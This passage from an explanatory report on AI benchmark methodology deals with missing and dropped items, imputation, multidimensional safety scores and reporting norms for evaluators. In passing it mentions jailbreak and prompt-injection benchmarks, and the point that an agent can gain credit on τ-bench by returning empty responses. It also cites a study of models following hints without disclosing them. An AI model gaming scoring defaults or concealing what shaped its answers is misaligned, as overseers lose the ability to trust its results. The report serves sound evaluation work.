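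This is a fair way to compare the cost of the same successful work, and it stops a model from looking cheap because it gives up early. But it leaves out what the models spend on failures. Suppose two models each solve the same 40 of 100 tasks. One spends $1 on each success and $3 on each failure, and the other spends $1.25 on each success and $1 on each failure. The first is 20% cheaper on the tasks both solved, but it spends $5.50 in total per solved task, twice the other's $2.75. On the hacking benchmark, where both models scored 32%, the comparison can cover at most about a third of the challenges, and fewer if it used only the subset that DeepSeek V4 Pro took.

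Kimi K3, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, had a much larger gap. The *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reports that the two institutes ran only some of their cyber tests because of how the model was hosted. They estimated its overall cyber ability from the 41 tasks in ExploitBench alone, while their estimates for other models used more tasks from more areas of hacking. The institutes disclosed this and published a wider confidence interval for Kimi K3.

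The wider interval correctly reflects that 41 tasks give a less precise estimate than several hundred. But all 41 involve flaws in V8, the program that runs web-page code in the Chrome browser. The interval is calculated as if they were a small sample of hacking tasks in general, so it doesn't cover the chance that a model is unusually good or bad at this kind.

CAISI's July results suggest that this chance is substantial. On ExploitBench, Claude Mythos Preview scored 57.2% and GPT-5.5 scored 40.7%, so Mythos Preview's odds of success were almost twice GPT-5.5's. If a single cyber ability explained the scores on both benchmarks, and the items within each benchmark were about equally hard, GPT-5.5's 70.5% on the hacking challenges would imply about 82% for Mythos Preview. It scored 65.6%. The calculation is rough, but this shortfall is far larger than the standard errors, and someone with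 only the ExploitBench results would have picked the wrong leader on the hacking challenges.

Two results that don't use the IRT estimate support the main conclusion that Kimi K3 ranks between GLM-5.2 and the most capable US models. UK AISI and CAISI also ran it on a 32-step simulated attack on a company network, where it reached step 17 on average, compared with 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for those US models. Its ExploitBench score was also between theirs. Kimi K3's exact position on the scale still depends on the IRT estimate.

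### When one ability is not enough

All these IRT estimates assume that one ability explains a model's results on every item. *BenchMIRT* (2026), from the US research institute Ai2, tested this assumption on 100 open-weight models, using more than 34,000 questions from six reasoning benchmarks and ten safety benchmarks. Ai2 fitted a version of IRT that allows several abilities, without using information about what each benchmark was meant to measure. It found two main dimensions, general reasoning and safety, and found both again each time it repeated the analysis.

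Estimating a model's missing safety scores from its reasoning scores can therefore give badly wrong results. Scores on WildJailbreak, a test built mostly from attempts to trick models into harmful answers, correlated at only 0.14 with reasoning ability, so reasoning accounts for about 2% of the variation between models on that test. Two models with identical maths and science results could have very different safety training, but an estimate based on a single ability would give them the same safety score.

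A benchmark's label doesn't always show which other results can be used to estimate a missing score. BBQ, the test of social bias in HELM Safety, had a correlation of 0.85 with reasoning and almost none with safety, so reasoning results might give a reasonable estimate of a missing BBQ score. WMDP, which tests dangerous knowledge and counts a lack of it as the safe result, had a correlation of −0.89 with reasoning. A one-parameter model would wrongly predict higher WMDP scores for more able AI models, because it assumes that they do better on every item.

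Fonseca Rivera and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with different models and benchmarks. A single factor explained 47% of the variation in models' abilities across their eight safety benchmarks, while three factors, which they labelled refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77%. Refusal strictness and truthfulness were almost unrelated, so even results from another safety benchmark can be useless for estimating a missing result. They caution that their data don't clearly settle whether there are two factors or three, but for practical purposes either number is enough to reject a single safety ability.

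Fitting several abilities helps only if the model took some items that measure the relevant one. If a model took no safety items, its safety estimate depends only on the software's starting assumptions and the relation between reasoning and safety in the other models. That relation may not hold for a model whose developer did much more or less safety training than usual.

Items can also be harder for one developer's models than for another's. Stewart and colleagues compared 21 OpenAI models with 11 Anthropic models on HarmBench and found that the two groups passed a handful of items at different rates, even when matched on overall refusal ability. Most of these differences disappeared when they matched models separately on each type of request, which suggests that using a single overall score caused many of them. The samples were small, and real differences between developers could remain.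 Before estimating missing results for one company's models, an evaluator should check that the estimates are accurate for that company's other models.

The best way to test any imputation is to hide results the evaluator already has, predict them and compare. Ai2 did this with BenchMIRT, which predicted 79% of hidden answers correctly, against 70% for a simpler method that assumes a model will do as well on each question as it does on the benchmark overall. But when items were hidden at random, the plain benchmark average ranked models slightly better than BenchMIRT, so the more complex method is hard to justify in that case. To test imputation for an applicability filter, the evaluator should hide all results on the kinds of items the filter removed, such as every image prompt, for models that took them. The models Ai2 used all date from March 2025 or earlier, so anyone using its estimates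 for newer ones should repeat the test.

### Which repair supports which claim

| Repair | Claim it can support | When it misleads |
|---|---|---|
| Common subset | A did better than B on these items | Readers take the result as one about the full suite |
| Missing items count as failures | This system completes this share of everything assigned to it | The evaluator caused the gaps, or the claim is that a model lacks a dangerous ability |
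| Missing items count as passes | This product responds safely to this share of requests, including those it can't receive | The request could reach the model in another form |
| Separate scores by category | A did better than B on text; nobody has tested B on images | Categories are very small, or mix different abilities |
| Combined ranks | A tends to place above B across these tasks | Developers skip the tasks on which they would rank low |
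| Imputation | B would probably score about this much if someone ran the missing items | The missing items differ from those behind the estimate, or no version of the item exists that B could take |
| IRT | A probably has more of one specified ability than B, though they took different items | The items measure several abilities, or too few models link the two sets |

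## What an evaluation report should say about dropped items

Readers can't rescore two models on the items they share, or work out how far a score could move, unless they know how many items each model was given and which were dropped. Often only the evaluator has that information. Existing guidance covers only part of what the evaluator should publish, and the gaps matter for comparing models.

### What existing guidance asks for

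*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025), a standard for the reports that developers publish with new models, has the most detailed requirements. Its first version covers benchmarks of chemical and biological capabilities. To meet the minimum requirement, which earns half a point, a report must give the number of items the model was tested on. If those items came from a longer test, a full point also requires the size of the original test and an explanation of how the evaluator chose the subset. If the same rule applied to InjecAgent, a report that gave "116 items" for Llama-3.1-8B without mentioning the other 184 would still earn half a point.

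STREAM has two other useful rules. The information must be in the same document as the score, so a count published elsewhere earns no credit. If refusals affected a result, the developer should disclose how much they did, for example by giving the number of items the model refused.

However, STREAM's checklist doesn't cover which items are missing or whether the AI models in a comparison took the same ones. It is stricter about comparisons with people, requiring disclosure if human experts answered only a random subset of the questions or only those in their own field. Disclosing an overall exclusion rate may not be enough. In one of the sample answers, expert graders exclude the 7% of responses on which they can't agree. If that figure covered two models, readers couldn't tell whether one had lost 2% of its responses and the other 12%.

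NIST published a draft guide to automated benchmark testing, AI 800-2, in January 2026. The last of its three parts covers analysing and reporting results, according to NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. According to Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), the draft advises evaluators to "consider reporting both aggregate statistics and item-level results", which leaves item-level reporting optional. Item-level results would let readers count the dropped items if the file has a row for every item, including those with no score.

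The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science built on that draft in its July 2026 guidance for outside evaluators. The guidance treats the choice of items as part of the test protocol and recommends keeping full logs, recording whether safeguards were on and sorting failures into categories. An evaluator who did all this could disclose dropped items well, but the guidance doesn't recommend publishing a count of them. It also excludes refusal tests and most of the special problems of testing agents, areas where filters and missing tools cause many of the gaps in results.

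The same guidance recommends that evaluators adjust their prompts on 70% to 80% of the items and report a score on the rest, so that they don't tune the prompts to the test. On a 200-item suite, this deliberately shrinks the counted set to between 40 and 60 items, ideally picked at random. The guidance asks evaluators to document the split and the reasons for it. They should also use the same split for every model they compare.

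Other guidance is mainly for people who build benchmarks. *BetterBench* (2024) includes a checklist for improving them, and *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) has one for tests of agents. McCaslin and colleagues note that the agent checklist requires authors to disclose a benchmark's limitations and explain how to interpret its results. Those disclosures can't cover a decision someone makes later, when running the finished benchmark on a model that can't take all of it. Bean and colleagues' advice on adapting an existing dataset comes closer to covering that decision.

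*Risk Management for Mitigating Benchmark Failure Modes* (2025) considers benchmarks from the user's perspective. It identifies 57 ways 26 popular benchmarks could mislead people, through bias, variance, poor coverage or readers' misunderstanding of the evidence. Dropping items can cause all four problems.

### Eight proposed norms

The norms below are proposals. Some extend the guidance above, and the rest follow from the arithmetic of missing items.

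1. Print the number of items counted and the size of the full suite beside every score, as in "92% (100 of 200 items counted)". This prevents readers from taking a score on half a benchmark for a score on all of it. The shorter form "92% (100/200)" is a bad idea because it looks like 100 passes out of 200.

2. Publish a results file with one row for every item in the full suite, including items the model never received. Each row should give the item's identifier, its result and, if it has no result, a reason such as "no image input", "prompt blocked", "server error" or "grader unreadable". Without the empty rows, a gap is invisible. Without the reasons, readers can't separate random losses from those that depend on the content.

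3. State the rule for leaving items out, and whether the evaluator fixed it before seeing any results. Otherwise an evaluator can pick the rule that gives the best score. Model A scores 84.5% on the full suite, but 89.4% if the evaluator decides afterwards that image prompts are out of scope. CAISI set a precedent in its evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, for which it committed to its set of benchmarks in advance. If an unexpected fault forces a change after the run, the report should give the score under both rules.

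4. For each model, give the number of blocks, errors and unreadable answers, and explain how they were scored. A default in the scoring code can otherwise decide the result. The agent benchmark τ-bench, for example, counts empty responses as successes, according to *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks*, so an agent can gain credit by returning nothing.

5. When comparing models, give their scores on the common subset. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) explains that when the company calls a model "safer than its predecessor", it means that the model scored better on a set of evaluations. If the old model took image prompts and the new one didn't, the new model could score better without behaving any more safely.

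6. Give the worst-case bounds for each model whenever the report ranks models on the full suite. This prevents a ranking from resting on results nobody has. If the bounds overlap, the evaluator should state the assumption behind the ranking.

7. Report a conditional rate together with the rate per prompt and the number of prompts that met the condition. In Young's study of hints, DeepSeek-R1 and MiniMax-M2.5 looked about equally open by the conditional rate, although R1 followed hints without disclosing them on about twice as many prompts.

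8. Change the name of the score when a whole kind of item is missing. Model B's 92% should appear as "text prompts only", so that it keeps its limits when someone copies it into another table. Losing two items to a server fault doesn't call for a new name, because the count is enough.

The second norm also makes comparisons more precise. A was safe on 98 of the text prompts and B on 92, so A failed two and B failed eight. If both of A's failures are among B's eight, the 95% confidence interval for the 6-point gap runs from 1.3 to 10.7 points. If neither is, it runs from −0.1 to 12.1, which includes zero. The two percentages are the same in both cases, so readers need a file of item results to tell which interval applies.

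Evaluators can handle the eighth norm with version numbers, which the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science already recommends for evaluation code. When Epoch AI overhauled the agent program and environments for its own runs of SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, it moved to version 2.0.0, retested key models and left older results out of its default chart. Evaluators should do the same when the list of items changes. Yu and colleagues recommend describing scores with terms such as "observed frequency" instead of "probability", which readers may take to apply beyond the prompts tested. They also recommend that benchmark authors list the risks their tests leave out, and an evaluator who drops items should update that list.

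### A diagram of where the items went

CONSORT, a set of guidelines for reporting clinical trials, includes a diagram that would suit benchmarks well. It tracks participants from recruitment to the final analysis, showing how many left each treatment group at each stage and why. McCaslin and colleagues cite CONSORT as an example of a standard that helped an established field.

In a benchmark version, each model replaces a treatment group, and items replace patients. The table below shows this for Models A and B and for an invented Model D, which can process every kind of item but sits behind a provider's filter.

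| Stage | Model A | Model B | Model D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full suite | 200 | 200 | 200 |
| Left out before the run | 0 | 60 (no tool calling), 40 (no image input) | 0 |
| Sent to the model | 200 | 100 | 200 |
| Lost during the run | 0 | 0 | 12 (prompt blocked), 5 (server error) |
| Responses received | 200 | 100 | 183 |
| Lost after the run | 0 | 0 | 3 (grader unreadable) |
| Counted | 200 | 100 | 180 |
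| Safe | 169 | 92 | 153 |
| Score on counted items | 84.5% | 92% | 85% |

D appears to be half a point ahead of A, but its full-suite score could be anywhere from 76.5% to 86.5%. If the claim is about D as a product, its 12 blocked prompts count as safe, which narrows the range to 82.5–86.5%. A's score is inside both ranges, so the results don't support ranking one above the other in either case. A reader can work all of this out from the diagram.

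If a metric is conditional, the report should add a row for the number of responses that met the condition. For Llama-3.1-8B on InjecAgent, that row would show a fall from 300 responses to 116.

Benchmarks have an advantage over trials because they can test two models on exactly the same items, whereas a trial's treatment groups contain different people and random assignment only makes the groups similar on average. An evaluator who knows which items were dropped for each model can therefore compare the models item by item.

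### A sample disclosure

This is a complete disclosure for Models A and B. The scores are the same as before, but the retries, unreadable answers and overlap between the two models' failures are added for illustration.

| Part | Entry |
|---|---|
| Claim | How often each model itself responds safely to harmful requests it can receive. These results don't cover deployed products. |
| Configuration | Model A took text, images and tools. Model B took text only. Provider filters were off for both. Each model had one scored attempt per item. |
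| Scores | Model A, full suite: 84.5% (200 of 200 items counted). Model B, text prompts only: 92% (100 of 200 items counted). |
| Items left out | Model A: none. Model B: 60 tool-use tasks (no tool calling) and 40 image prompts (no image input). We found no other form of these items that would test the same thing. The results file lists each one. |
| Rule | We left out an item if the developer's documentation states that the model can't take that kind of input or call tools. We fixed this rule before the first run and applied it to both models. |
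| Blocks, errors and unreadable answers | No filter blocked an item. Server errors interrupted three items for A and one for B, and we reran all four. B gave two unreadable answers, which stayed unreadable after a retry, and we counted them as failures. Leaving them out would raise B's score to 93.9%. |
| Same items | On the 100 text prompts, A scored 98% and B scored 92%. The gap is 6 points, with a 95% interval of 1.3 to 10.7. |
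| Possible full-suite scores | Model A: 84.5%. Model B: 46% to 96%. |
| Conditional metrics | None. |
| Conclusion | A responded safely to more of the text prompts. We can't tell which model is safer on the full suite. |

The conclusion is much weaker than "Model B leads by 7.5 points", which is what the two headline scores seem to show.

### Objections to disclosure

The most serious objection to listing dropped items is that the list can leak the test. Developers could train on leaked prompts, and some prompts in a dangerous-capability test are hazardous in themselves. A report can list private items by number without revealing any of their text. But if the prompts are public, an attacker could use a list of the ones a filter blocked to work out which ones got through.

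In that case, the evaluator can publish counts by category. Readers can use these to calculate the worst-case bounds and, with a score for each category, to correct for an uneven mix. But they can't find the common subset from counts alone, because two models that each lost ten cyber items may have lost different ones.

Evaluators can use hashes to compare their lists of dropped items without revealing the prompts. A hash is a short code that software calculates from a text, and the same text always gives the same code. Anyone who guesses a prompt can hash it and check whether it is on the list, but evaluators can prevent this by combining each prompt with a secret key before hashing it and sharing the key only with one another. They also need to start from identical files, because one extra space changes the code.

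For the most sensitive tests, an auditor can see the full list instead. McCaslin and colleagues similarly recommend that developers give other hazardous details to an independent body, such as a government AI security institute, and print that body's statement in the report. An auditor with both models' results could calculate the common-subset score and confirm the reasons for the gaps, while the public would see only the totals.

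A weaker objection is that this reporting takes too much work. Rescoring models on a common subset needs no new runs, and evaluation software already records most of the necessary information. When McCaslin and colleagues wrote sample answers for their standard, a few sentences were enough for many of the criteria. Finding out why items failed takes the most work, since someone may have to read hundreds of logs. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests using AI models to scan logs and checking a sample of their labels against human ones. A small evaluator who can't do even that can still publish the counts and label the reasons "unknown". Readers should then assume that the losses weren't random.

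To avoid cluttering a table that covers 20 models and 10 benchmarks, a report can mark only the scores with missing items, as long as it states above the table that all the others cover the full suite. The longer disclosure can go in an appendix.

A developer might also worry that disclosing dropped items invites criticism. OpenAI named the 23 SWE-bench Verified tasks it had left out, and a critic then counted them all as failures. A company that hadn't disclosed its omissions might have avoided this. The best answer is for readers to trust a score less when they don't know how many items were dropped, because it could be further off than a score with 23 named omissions, which has known bounds.

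### The minimum for a footnote

If there is room for only one note under a table, it should give the number of items counted, the size of the full suite, the reason for the difference and the rival's score on the same items. For Model B, it could read:

> 100 of 200 items counted (no image input or tool calling). On the same 100 items, Model A scored 98%.

Readers can calculate B's bounds of 46% and 96% from this note and the published 92%.

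Sometimes the evaluator doesn't have the rival model's results on each item, for example because the score comes from another company's announcement. The second sentence should then be a warning, such as "Model A's score covers all 200 items, so the two are not directly comparable."

### What to do about an undisclosed subset

A reader who suspects that a score leaves items out can often learn something without the evaluator's help.

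1. Look up the size of the full suite in the benchmark's original paper, and compare it with any count in the report. Check the footnotes and appendices for phrases such as "valid responses", "validated subset" or "supported tasks". Also check whether the model can take every kind of item. If a text-only model has a score on a benchmark that includes pictures, something happened to the picture items.

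2. Check whether the score is possible. With one attempt per item and simple pass-or-fail scoring, a 200-item suite can only give multiples of 0.5%, so nobody can score 84.3% on it. But 118 out of 140 is 84.3%, and the invented suite has 140 items without its tool-use tasks. This is only a clue, because averaging several runs or weighting the items can also produce odd figures. OpenAI's 74.9% for GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified doesn't fit a single run on either 477 or 500 tasks, so it is probably an average.

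3. If the report gives the counts, calculate the bounds. If it doesn't, calculate how many missing items would put the lead in doubt. When two models are missing the same share of items, a lead of L is certain only if that share is below L/(1 + L), with both written as fractions. For B's apparent lead of 7.5 points, the limit is just under 7%, or 13 of the 200 items. For small leads, the limit is roughly the lead itself, so a 1-point lead needs about 99% of the items.

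4. Look for published item results. If the rival's results are public and the report names the missing items, rescore the rival without them. Also look for an evaluator who ran one list of items on every model.

5. Ask the evaluator four questions. How many items counted for each model, and which were missing? What was the rule for leaving them out, and when was it fixed? How did you score blocks, errors and unreadable answers? What did each model score on the items that all of them took?

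6. If the evaluator doesn't answer, treat the score as a result on an unknown part of the benchmark. It may still show that a model can do something dangerous, but not that the model is safer than a rival or lacks a dangerous ability.
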